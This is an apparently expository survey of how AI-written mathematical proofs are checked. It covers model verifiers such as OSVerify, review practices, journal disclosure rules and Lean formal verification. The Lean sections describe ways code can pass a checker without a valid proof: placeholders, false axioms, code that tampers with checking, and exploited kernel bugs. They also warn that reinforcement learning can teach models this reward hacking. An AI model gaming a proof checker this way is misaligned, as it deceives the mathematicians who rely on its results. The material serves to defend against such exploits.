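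A zero means that the method rejected so many valid proofs that it could stay within the limit only by passing everything. On FirstProof-Eval, voting with gpt-oss-120b caught about 21 of the 59 invalid proofs, OSVerify caught 34, and OSVerify with the trained validator caught 37. A specialist would still have to read the other 22. On the Putnam set, voting caught 41% of invalid proofs and OSVerify caught 86% when both used about 128,000 tokens per proof, so the improvement does not come simply from more computing.

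The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs they used to measure the results. When they set the threshold on separate Putnam proofs, OSVerify still caught 45 of the 58 invalid proofs (78%) and wrongly rejected two of the 50 valid ones. They report no such test for research problems.

Authorship may also have made the Putnam set easier. Its valid proofs are all official solutions and its invalid ones were all written by models, so a verifier could do better by learning to recognize human writing. Training helped most on this set and did not help on Hard2Verify, where models wrote every proof. Nie and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference, arguing that the untrained validator already confirmed almost all the real errors the proposer found on Hard2Verify, so training had little to add.

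### Why a named error is easier to judge

OSVerify relies on the idea that checking a proposed error is easier than finding one. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n is true for every n from 0 to 39, so someone looking for a mistake could try dozens of values without success. But once somebody suggests n = 40, one line of arithmetic disproves the claim: 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41².

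The same is true of many errors in proofs. Nie and colleagues found five solutions in Hard2Verify that human experts had wrongly labeled as valid. One, about cutting a rectangle into smaller rectangles with no three sharing a corner, assumed that every cut must run all the way across. This is false, because you can cut a square in half horizontally and then cut only the bottom half vertically.

Nie and colleagues compared how well gpt-oss-120b judged whole First Proof solutions with how well it judged individual proposed errors. Given one valid and one invalid solution, the model ranked them correctly about 68% of the time. Given one substantial error and one that was minor or not real, it ranked them correctly about 90% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

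This supports the division of labor, although GPT-6 Astra, not a human expert, decided which proposed errors were substantial. The 90% also doesn't measure how often the proposer finds the real error, which is the harder task. The validator can't confirm an error that the proposer never suggests.

### Mistakes in research papers

The system's authors and their collaborators reported the most impressive results, which come from research papers. Liu, who describes several of the cases, is an author of both the OSVerify paper and the Manin constant proof discussed below.

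OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra, found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems in their fields. OpenAI's internal models had overlooked these mistakes. According to Nie and colleagues, human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision. A filter that discarded all 11 papers would have lost results that their authors could repair, so for papers like these, a description of the error is more useful than a verdict on whether the proof is correct.

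Chi, Liu and Nie wrote an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a statement in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found a mistake that affected three places in the draft, and suggested how to fix them. Liu reports that OSVerify was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that OSVerify's procedure made the difference.

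The mistakes were more serious in another of Liu's cases, Tang's AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer. OSVerify found a major error in the proof. After GPT-6 Pro repaired it, three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof.

These are good reasons to try the system on a new proof, but they do not give its error rate on research papers. To estimate that rate, someone with no stake in OSVerify would have to choose the papers in advance, then count both the false alarms and the errors it missed.

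### When the author and the checker make the same mistake

All 12 reviews of the Manin draft missed the mistake. If each had an independent 50% chance of finding it, the chance of all 12 missing it would be 1 in 4,096. Even with a 20% chance each, it would be only about 7%. So either the mistake was very hard for every reviewer to find, or the reviewers tended to miss the same things. If they tended to miss the same things, their errors are correlated, and the twelfth review adds much less assurance than the first.

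A bigger problem is that the author and the checker tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model has learned that a double cover has twice the Euler characteristic of the space it covers, but not that this can fail for infinite spaces. It may misuse the rule when it writes a proof, then approve that step when it checks the proof. Checking in a fresh context hides the author's reasoning from the checker, but the model still has the same gap in its knowledge.

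Repeated revision makes a verifier's blind spots a bigger problem. The author fixes the errors the verifier detects after each rejection, so any that remain in the accepted version are ones it missed. Barkallah and colleagues cite earlier work on systems of this kind, which found that a grader could overlook the same basic mistake in a whole family of proofs. The remedy was to take individual lemmas out of the proof and check them in a fresh context.

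Using a verifier from another company might help, but the evidence is mixed. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no tendency for verifiers to favor proofs by models from their own family. That result is an average, though, and a verifier could show no overall bias while still missing its own family's typical mistakes. Models from different companies also share blind spots, as the false algebra statement showed. Specialists agreed with every proof that the QED system accepted, even though GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs.

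### How much a pass is worth

A confirmed error comes with a location and a reason, so another reader can check it without reading the rest of the proof. A pass means only that the verifier found nothing serious enough to reject the proof, so confirming it requires checking the whole proof again.

The value of a pass also depends on the share of proofs that are valid, as in the review-cost formula. If 5% are valid, a pass from the trained version of OSVerify on FirstProof-Eval raises the chance that a proof is valid to only about 12%, compared with about 71% if half are valid.

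An error report also needs confirmation, since about a quarter of the objections in the First Proof experiment did not match anything the referees had found. But confirming a reported error usually takes much less work than confirming that a proof the model has passed is correct.

For now, a pass from a language model mainly helps people decide which proofs to read next. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify as the verifier in Rethlas to work on three open statements related to the Langlands program, a network of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. OSVerify passed the final proofs, and human experts then read and confirmed all three.

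## Which review practices save human referees work?

Somebody still has to read the proofs that pass a filter, however well it works. How long this takes depends partly on how the author prepared the proof and how the referee reads it. Three reviews from 2026 have unusually detailed public records. They cover OpenAI's ten August results, its disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, and a proof about random rotations that a researcher found with AI. The evidence is limited to cases in which a practice caught an error, exposed a false alarm or made a proof easier to read, because nobody timed the same review with and without a given practice.

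### Eighteen reports on ten proofs

Sienicki and Sienicki found that no confirmed error survived in a main August result. Their finding rests on 18 documents, not 18 independent reviewers, and some of the reports may have started as AI output. They distinguish reports people wrote alone, reports people wrote with AI help, and AI analyses that a person checked and adopted. They leave a report unclassified if the archive doesn't show which kind it is. They also disclose that they took part in the reviews and used AI in writing the audit.

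Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, most needs further checking. The conjecture gives a maximum volume for a convex shape whose center of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, the maximum is an area of 4.5. The more critical of the two assessments lists four places where the analysis is too compressed to verify, including some asymptotic estimates and the hypotheses behind a positivity argument, but it gives no counterexample. The next specialist can start with those four places instead of page one.

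A later theorem can sometimes save referees part of their work. The seventh chapter is about finding the point of a lattice, a regular grid in n dimensions, that is closest to a given target. OpenAI proved that getting within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest distance is computationally hard. A follow-up paper proved the same for any factor n^(1/8−ε), where ε is a small positive number. For n = 1,000,000, these factors are about 1.04 and just under 5.6. An answer within the smaller factor is also within the larger one, so if the larger factor is hard to achieve, the smaller one is too. If the new proof is correct and both papers use the same definitions and assumptions, OpenAI's conclusion no longer depends on OpenAI's proof.

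The fourth chapter has weaker support of this kind. OpenAI disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns groups and the algebras built from them, with an infinite family of counterexamples. Another mathematician, working independently of OpenAI but with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a single counterexample pair. If OpenAI's argument had a flaw, that pair would still disprove the conjecture, but it would not establish the infinite family.

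### The lost overbar

The false alarm in the sixth chapter shows how a careful reviewer can waste people's time. The chapter is about quantum parallel repetition, in which players who share entangled particles play n copies of a game at once. The question is how fast their chance of winning all n copies falls as n grows.

Write Wᵢ for winning game i, and W̄ᵢ, with an overbar, for losing it. Let D be a set of some of the games, and W_D the event that the players win all of those. The lemma in question has the condition

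(1/(n − |D|)) Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ,

where the sum runs over the games outside D. In words, if the players have won every game in D, their average chance of losing one of the others is more than δ.

A greedy argument can use such a condition. If the average chance of losing is above δ, then at least one of the remaining games has a chance of losing above δ. Adding that game to D multiplies the chance of winning everything in D by less than 1 − δ. With δ = 10%, 20 such additions bring the chance below 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

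Without the overbar, the condition is that the average chance of *winning* is above δ. Players who are certain to win every game satisfy this condition, but their chance of winning all the games in D stays at 100% however many we add. The lemma as extracted from the PDF is therefore false, and the reviewer was right to object to it.

Looking at the typeset page settled the matter, and Sienicki and Sienicki, who had worked on this review, withdrew the objection in a revised version dated August 25, 2026. The chapter had only one assessment, so no other report in the collection would have contradicted the objection if it had stood.

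### Rewriting the unit-distance proof

When OpenAI (2026) announced the disproof on May 20, the nine mathematicians published their own version of the argument, with individual comments, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The comments show that the nine did different jobs. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt to check correctness because he knew the number theory involved, and he writes that he was soon convinced. Timothy Gowers writes that he lacks the background for a detailed assessment and instead discusses what the result implies about AI.

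Erdős conjectured that n points in the plane have at most n unit distances, times a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The disproof gives sets with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances for some fixed ε above zero. It starts with a lattice in a space with many complex coordinates. Suppose the lattice contains a large set U of points whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. We collect the lattice points whose coordinates all have absolute value at most R. Adding a member of U to a lattice point whose coordinates all have absolute value at most R − 1 gives another point in the collection, exactly 1 away in every coordinate. A complex number is a point in the plane, so keeping just one coordinate of each point gives a planar set with a great many unit distances. The hard part is finding lattices with a large enough U, and algebraic number theory provides them.

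Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, said the model's proof was valid. It used many prime numbers and had to balance how many it used against the complexity of the number system containing the lattice. After reading it, Will Sawin saw that a single prime was enough. The rewritten version can use 101 as the prime and start from a number system built from the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33.

A reader can check some of the conditions by hand. Each of those five numbers has to be the remainder of some square on division by 101, and 45², 35², 44², 18² and 29² do leave remainders 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33. The proof also depends on an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems, which exists if a certain group is infinite. The group has 5 generators and at most 6 relations, and a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich shows that it is infinite if the number of relations is no more than 5²/4 = 6.25.

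This version gives an explicit exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, while the model's proof gave no value. A separate refinement by Sawin gives 1.014. Alon and colleagues also identified earlier papers with closely related ideas that the model's paper did not properly credit. With those references, a later reader can tell which parts are standard and which are new.

The complete rewritten proof is only a few pages long. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought its brevity made the checking relatively smooth, and that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer argument. The verdict of the nine has since held up. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that proves everything except two older theorems, one of them the result of Golod and Shafarevich. Its developers compared the statements of both theorems with the original sources by hand.

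Few proofs will get this treatment. The problem was famous, the argument turned out to be short, and OpenAI could recruit leading specialists, which nobody could do for each of the 372 October results. Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and that mathematicians are not prepared enough for this.

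### Four days on Kac's walk

A proof by a single author is closer to the usual situation. Tianle Liu (2026), in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*, describes how he found one with AI and which parts he had not yet checked. (He is not the Shurui Liu who wrote the notes on AI agents.)

Kac's walk produces a random rotation of n-dimensional space. Each step picks one of the N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs of coordinates at random and rotates the plane they span by a random angle. The new theorem gives an upper bound of order n² on the number of steps needed for the combined rotation to be close to uniformly random. The best earlier upper bound was of order n² log n.

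The lower bound of N steps is easy to prove, because the rotations form an N-dimensional space and t steps involve only t angles. With n = 3, for example, N is also 3, and two steps can reach only surfaces inside a three-dimensional space. With n = 2, N is 1, and a single random turn is exactly uniform. The hard part is the upper bound, which takes more than 80 pages to prove.

According to Tianle Liu's reconstruction, the search took about three days, and targeted repairs and consistency checks took about one more. He mainly used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Several agents worked in parallel on parts of the problem, and some looked for counterexamples to proposed lemmas. They found that some lemmas were too strong, and he removed those. Where possible, the agents also recalculated the finite algebraic parts exactly. A collaborator had Claude Opus 5 audit the paper twice.

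He checked the theorem statement, the overall structure, the main reductions and the cited sources himself. When he posted the paper on August 29, he had not finished checking several long technical derivations line by line, so he called it a preliminary proof report and asked readers to point out errors. His account is good evidence that counterexample searches remove false lemmas, but not of how many false lemmas remain.

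The paper ends with a table that lists the proof's 11 stages, what each relies on, and where to find it. A reader interested only in the lower bound can read one row, for a stage that relies on a standard theorem. Most of the upper-bound stages depend on earlier ones, so an error in the first would invalidate the argument for much of what follows, and a referee should probably start there. These stages also use an estimate from another group's preprint, posted the same month, which the referee may have to check.

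### Practices with evidence behind them

Some practices have already caught errors or corrected false alarms:

- *Read the full text of every cited theorem.* This has the strongest support, since unsupported citations were behind nine of the failed submissions in the June round of First Proof. Rethlas already enforces such a rule. To avoid the trouble it had with a copyrighted book, users can obtain such books themselves, as Shurui Liu advises, and give them to the agent.
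- *Read the statement before the proof.* Most of Aletheia's technically correct answers in the Erdős study were for a misread question. People misread too. Gowers at first misunderstood what OpenAI had told him about unit distances and spent an evening believing that the model had proved the conjecture.
- *Try small and extreme cases.* Rethlas has written instructions for this. The agent constructs a simpler case, makes sure that it satisfies every assumption, and then checks whether the conclusion holds. The middle step is easy to forget, but an example that breaks an assumption refutes nothing. Passing such tests does not prove a lemma, of course.
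- *Go back to the source when an objection turns on a symbol.* The evidence is a single case, the lost overbar, but the check takes minutes. Shurui Liu also recommends giving AI agents LaTeX files, the format in which mathematicians usually write papers, instead of PDFs where possible. A LaTeX file contains an explicit command for each overbar, which makes it harder to lose.

Other practices have good arguments for them, but no one has measured how much time they save. After the statement, it makes sense to read the load-bearing steps, which are easier to find with a published dependency map. In one run, Pharos, the group of agents that found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, produced 273 verified facts, of which the final proof used only four. A referee with the map can ignore the other 269. (The facts are not small, since each takes an agent an hour or two.)

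Reviewers need only a few sentences to record what nobody has checked, as a reviewer of the first August chapter did. Without such notes, the next person may recalculate the same constant and skip the same estimates. A short rewritten proof probably saves the most time per reader, but someone has to understand the original well enough to write it.

### Who answers for a proof

Professional rules can require authors to give referees some of this information. The broadest set of recommendations is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

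In their declaration, Alper and colleagues ask mathematicians to include a section on the tools they used, give precise and complete references, and provide formal proofs where feasible. Human authors alone remain responsible for correctness, including the accuracy of citations. Alper and colleagues also suggest measures for professional societies, such as requiring a human description of the central arguments or an outside review before submission. They consider press releases and blog posts useful additions to peer review but not substitutes for it.

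These recommendations are voluntary. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman argues that they do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. That criticism may be fair for the parts about credit and authorship, but complete references help referees regardless.

Journals can enforce their rules. The *Submission Guidelines* of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, require a declaration of AI use with every manuscript. If AI contributed an idea or a proof, authors should describe the contribution and state where it appears in the paper. Authors must be human and take full responsibility, so the October manuscripts, which named only "OpenAI" as their author, would not qualify. Stating the location helps most when AI contributed one or two lemmas, because the referee can check those for the kinds of error that models tend to make. It helps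 very little when AI wrote nearly the whole proof.

The preprint server arXiv penalizes a narrower fault. As CERN Courier (2026) reported in July, authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist or a model's leftover instructions. According to the mathematics blog The Aperiodical, a banned author's later submissions must first be accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Moderators can apply the rule without reading the proof, since looking up a reference takes a minute. But the rule would rarely catch the more common fault in model-written proofs, which is citing a real paper for a theorem it doesn't contain.

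None of these rules guarantees that a person has read every line. Tianle Liu takes responsibility for all of his paper, including the derivations he has not finished checking. His readers therefore know whom to contact about an error, but they know which parts to distrust only because he volunteered that information. Requiring authors to state what they have not checked would help referees more than requiring another declaration of responsibility.

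### Proposals still to be tested

Disclosure can also be more specific. Guo (2026, *Evaluating mathematical merit*) proposes that authors say what they used AI for, such as searching the literature, repairing a proof or looking for counterexamples, as well as which product they used. A referee who knows that a model found the references has a reason to check them first.

All of this depends on people remembering to disclose AI use. In January, Tao (2026) suggested in *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs* that contributors to a shared Lean project should label AI-generated proofs. He noted that a voluntary disclosure sentence would be "all too easy to forget" and asked whether the software could prompt for it.

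Sienicki and Sienicki would like every review to begin with a standard header giving the exact version of the manuscript, the date, the reviewer's expertise, the scope of the checking, any use of AI and any unresolved dependencies. A reviewer could fill in most of this in a few minutes. The header would also help an editor combine partial reviews. If one specialist has checked the number theory and another the analysis, the editor can see whether anyone has checked the step that connects them. The August collection does not yet have such a header.

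ProofForum, Trombetti's site, would make this kind of cooperation public. He compares it to GitHub, where programmers suggest changes to each other's code. Readers could find errors, propose repairs or certify that a proof appears to be correct. Trombetti thinks people should get separate kinds of credit for generating a proof, verifying it and making it understandable to others. Referees normally get no public credit, so this might persuade more people to check proofs.

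ProofForum is still an experiment. Trombetti did not say in his September 2026 announcement how many proofs readers had checked or how many errors they had found. Few of the group-theory problems that his own papers on the site claim to solve are as well known as the unit-distance problem. Litt read the unit-distance proof because OpenAI asked him to, whereas ProofForum needs specialists to volunteer.

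## What does it establish that a proof was checked in Lean?

A successful check in Lean establishes that a formal statement follows from certain axioms and definitions, if the kernel works correctly. Nobody has to trust the language model that wrote the proof. This guarantee is far stronger than a pass from a model verifier, but it depends on a few further checks, and an announcement that a proof "was checked in Lean" doesn't show that anyone has done them.

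### Statements as types and proofs as objects

Programming languages sort data into types. The number 7 has one type and the word "seven" has another, so a compiler can reject code that multiplies "seven" by 2 before the program runs. Lean applies the same idea to mathematics. Each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is an object of the type "2 + 2 = 4". The type "2 + 2 = 5" is empty because the statement has no proof.

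A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying this function to a proof of A corresponds to the step in Hilbert's definition that derives Aᵢ from Aⱼ and "Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ". Checking a proof means confirming that an object has the type its author says it has.

Few people write these objects by hand. They write tactics, which are commands such as "substitute this equation", and Lean builds the object by running them. This short proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

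```
theorem even_sum (a b k m : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [ha, hb]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines state the theorem that if a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2(k + m). The third line substitutes for a and b, which leaves 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) to prove. The fourth uses a library theorem, `Nat.mul_add`, to multiply out the right-hand side. The two sides are then identical and the proof is complete.

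Lean passes the finished proof object to the kernel, which checks it without relying on the tactics. Sometimes the kernel also does most of the calculation. Naskrecki's *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* gives the example of 2 + 2 = 4, which the single tactic `decide` can prove by building a tiny object and leaving the calculation to the kernel. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes the part of Lean that builds these objects as "untrusted by design". If a tactic has a bug, or a model writes nonsense, the kernel should reject the result.

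### What Lean does with a missing step

If we delete the last line of the proof above, Lean reports an error and displays what remains to be proved, 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). Lean would not accept a statement that this step is clear in place of a proof. If we replace the line with `sorry`, Lean accepts the file but warns that the theorem uses `sorry`.

Lean also checks citations. If a proof cites a theorem that isn't in the library, Lean reports an unknown name. If the theorem exists, its statement has to fit the step that cites it, and the proof has to supply every hypothesis. Benjamin Friedman's post for Proofs and Prompts includes an unfinished Lean proof that √2 is irrational. Lean has underlined in red the line that cites a library fact to show that the numerator and denominator have no common factor.

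Many of the failed First Proof attempts could not have passed a check in Lean. For example, a formal proof that used the rule about double covers and Euler characteristics would have to include a proof that the space is finite. A model could avoid this requirement only by leaving a placeholder, adding the false claim as an axiom, or exploiting a bug in the software.

### Four questions to ask

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, runs a blog called the Xena Project. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four questions to ask about any collection of Lean code, especially if AI wrote it:

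1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel?

Only someone who knows the subject can answer the first question, because Lean cannot check whether a statement is the intended one. Software can mostly answer the other three. When the post appeared on November 12, nobody had systematically run these tests on many of OpenAI's October papers, although Buzzard had no reason to think any would fail.

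### Compiling 13 million lines

To compile a project, Lean reads the files, builds the proof objects and passes them to the kernel. The result depends on the version of Lean, which has a new release every month. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore asks authors to publish a complete project that records the versions it uses, rather than a standalone file. It also warns readers to make sure that the build includes the file with the main theorem, because otherwise the project can compile successfully even if that file contains many errors.

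Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by AI agents checked its own 26 Lean files against the four questions. Two files no longer compiled under the newest release because Lean had changed since the agents wrote them. The agents repaired both without changing any theorem's statement. So a failure to compile doesn't show that a theorem is false, or even that its proof was ever wrong.

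Very large projects can be hard to compile at all. The largest formal proof of a famous theorem before the Riemann hypothesis was Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. Two months later, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which took Wiles a year to repair, partly with Richard Taylor. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a community effort to formalize the proof began in 2024, and people expected it to take years.

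In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, of which roughly 2.5 million are generated boilerplate. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities.

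Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. He put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do, but his computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the code compiled there.

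Anthropic's agents had to distinguish between a proof whose parts each compile and one that compiles as a whole. They worked on Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a dependency graph of theorems and checks them one at a time. The platform checks each theorem by assuming the theorems directly below it in the graph, with `sorry` in place of their proofs. This saves a lot of computing but misses circular arguments, because two theorems that relied on each other would both pass.

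When the platform marked the final theorem "Proved" on August 17, one of the agents told the team that the work was not finished. They still had to download and recompile the whole tree elsewhere, compare each proof with the statement on the platform, and confirm that the graph had no loops and no unproved theorems at the bottom. Such loops cannot occur in an ordinary Lean build, because a theorem can use only what Lean has already accepted.

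The record of the run also shows why the reliability of the proof's authors hardly matters. On the last day, an agent acting as a reviewer passed a false lemma. Before anyone tried to prove it, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case the reviewer had only argued about. Had the agents missed the error, they would have wasted time looking for a proof that the kernel would accept, but the false lemma could not have supported Fermat's Last Theorem.

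### Placeholders and added axioms

Code can compile and still contain gaps. Besides using `sorry`, an author can add any statement as an axiom, including a false one. For example, they could add the claim from the faulty proof about √4, that if 4 divides p² then 4 divides p. Lean would then accept a proof that √4 is irrational. It would also accept a proof that 4 divides 2 and, from that contradiction, a proof of any statement.

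The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, exposes both tricks. It lists every axiom that the proof depends on, including those used by the lemmas it cites. A placeholder shows up as `sorryAx`, and an added axiom shows up under its own name. A complete proof should list nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext` treats two statements that imply each other as equal.
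- `Quot.sound` allows us to treat equivalent objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type that has one, even if we have no rule for choosing it.

This is more reliable than searching the files for the word "sorry". A search can miss a placeholder in another project that the theorem depends on, and it can flag files that contain one for a good reason. Sienicki and Sienicki report that the main formal results for OpenAI's ten August papers have no placeholders, but that the accompanying test files can include some deliberately.

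The list of axioms shows what a particular proof used, which may be more than the theorem requires. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem about even numbers whose proof used two of Lean's three standard axioms in version 4.35.0 and all three in 4.36.0, although nobody had edited the file. The newer version used a different library proof of a routine fact. The difference matters only to people who want to avoid `Classical.choice`, which most mathematicians use freely.

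Lean's logic is slightly stronger than ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Earlier work had shown that Lean is consistent if and only if ZFC remains consistent when extended with an infinite supply of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove that Lean and this extended set theory also have the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A Lean proof of such a statement therefore shows that it follows from a modest extension of ZFC, but not necessarily from ZFC alone.

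### Rechecking code that nobody has read

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of Lean's official reference manual, distinguishes between honest and malicious code. Honest code may contain mistakes, but its author is trying to write a valid proof. Malicious code is written to mislead the user or exploit the system, and the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category.

This is a sensible precaution, because a Lean file can contain programs that run while it compiles. Such a program could interfere with the checking or with the messages a user sees, including the list of axioms. If developers train a model by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts its output, the model may learn to get its output accepted without a valid proof, even if it has no intent to deceive. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom de Moura quotes, warns that reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding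 these backdoors".

The manual recommends a tool called Comparator for such code. The user supplies a list of permitted axioms and a *challenge* file, which contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. The author's code goes in a *solution* file. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the result for checking. According to its instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, a successful run guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses no axioms outside the list, and passes the kernel's check.

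The guarantee holds only if the sandbox works and the user has not compiled the solution beforehand, because compiling it might have altered the challenge file. Comparator also cannot check whether the challenge states the theorem the user had in mind. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used the statement in Mathlib, which human reviewers had already checked.

Comparator originally relied only on Lean's own kernel. It can now also use a second kernel, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Events in July 2026 gave users good reason to do so.

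### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a proof assistant accept a proof of a false statement. Like a false axiom, it can make every statement provable.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

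The disproof was invalid because it exploited a missing check in how the kernel handled certain complicated definitions. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

De Moura's post-mortem, dated August 1, mentions no genuine theorem that depended on the bug. An ordinary proof could not have triggered it by accident, because another part of Lean, which Kumar's code bypassed, performs the missing check before the definition reaches the kernel. The bug was in the program, not in Lean's underlying logic, so the developers could fix it without changing what counts as a proof.

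More worryingly for anyone checking AI-written code, the disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that its developers had since fixed. The disproof triggered both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

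If bugs in two kernels are independent, an accidental error is very unlikely to pass both. That reasoning is much weaker when someone, or a model in training, is searching for a proof that exploits whatever bugs exist. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Comparator with only the official kernel gave no protection against one soundness bug. The same setup did protect against another, fixed six days earlier, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that this earlier bug worked only if the malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, and Comparator keeps them apart.

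Some people suggested restricting the programs that Lean files can contain. De Moura rejected this because an attacker has other ways to get a bad definition to the kernel, and the kernel must be able to reject it on its own. The developers added tests for the exploit, tightened the kernel's checks, and made nanoda a default part of the public Comparator website, with daily updates. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI also helped them search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, and they found and fixed several more mistakes.

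### Are more kernels the answer?

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that independent kernels are worthwhile. Paulson is a developer of Isabelle, the proof assistant in which others checked the Jacobian counterexample. Isabelle does not need to store proof objects. Its programming language allows only a small set of approved operations to create a theorem, so every theorem is valid if those operations are. Lean stores a complete object for each proof, which uses a lot of memory. Paulson thinks this also leads Lean's developers to put too much into the kernel.

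The main advantage of a stored proof object is that a second program can check it. Paulson knew of no case in which such a program had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and the checker nanoda had just failed to catch one. He acknowledges that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

Two days later, de Moura's post-mortem provided some evidence to the contrary, reporting that nanoda caught all the additional bugs from the search with Selsam. These bugs came from a deliberate hunt, not from a false theorem that someone had believed, so they don't fully answer Paulson, but they do show that a second kernel can catch what the first one misses. However, The Lean Language Reference's notes for a later release describe another soundness bug that led both the official kernel and nanoda to accept a bogus proof, so a second kernel won't catch everything.

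Users also need current kernel versions. In the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for kernels, Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* contains a similar invalid proof. Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts the proof, but the current official kernel and nanoda both reject it.

In October, the developers made it much easier to use several kernels. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others:

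| Kernel | Written in | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | The one Lean normally uses |
| nanoda | Rust | Independent implementation |
| lean4lean | Lean | Closely follows the official kernel; proof of correctness unfinished |
| con-leche | Lean | Has a formal proof of consistency |
| con-ron | Rust | Translation of con-leche, with a proof that it follows the same method |

These five checkers are not independent. Lean4lean had the July bug too, because its developer had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. To guard against such bugs, con-leche comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. Since a contradiction has no model, con-leche should never accept a proof of one. Claude wrote both the kernel and this proof, under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

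The consistency proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent, and the official kernel checked the proof. This is somewhat circular, but it would cause trouble only if con-leche's proof contained an error that a bug in the official kernel let through. A fault in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program is a more realistic worry. Con-ron reduces that risk because it uses a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same fault.

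A soundness bug is unlikely to matter for a proof that a person wrote in good faith. If the code was written by an AI and nobody has read it, it makes sense to use Comparator with an up-to-date second kernel, or to run all five kernels. Artificial Wasteland's agents ran all five on their 26 files, and every kernel accepted every file.

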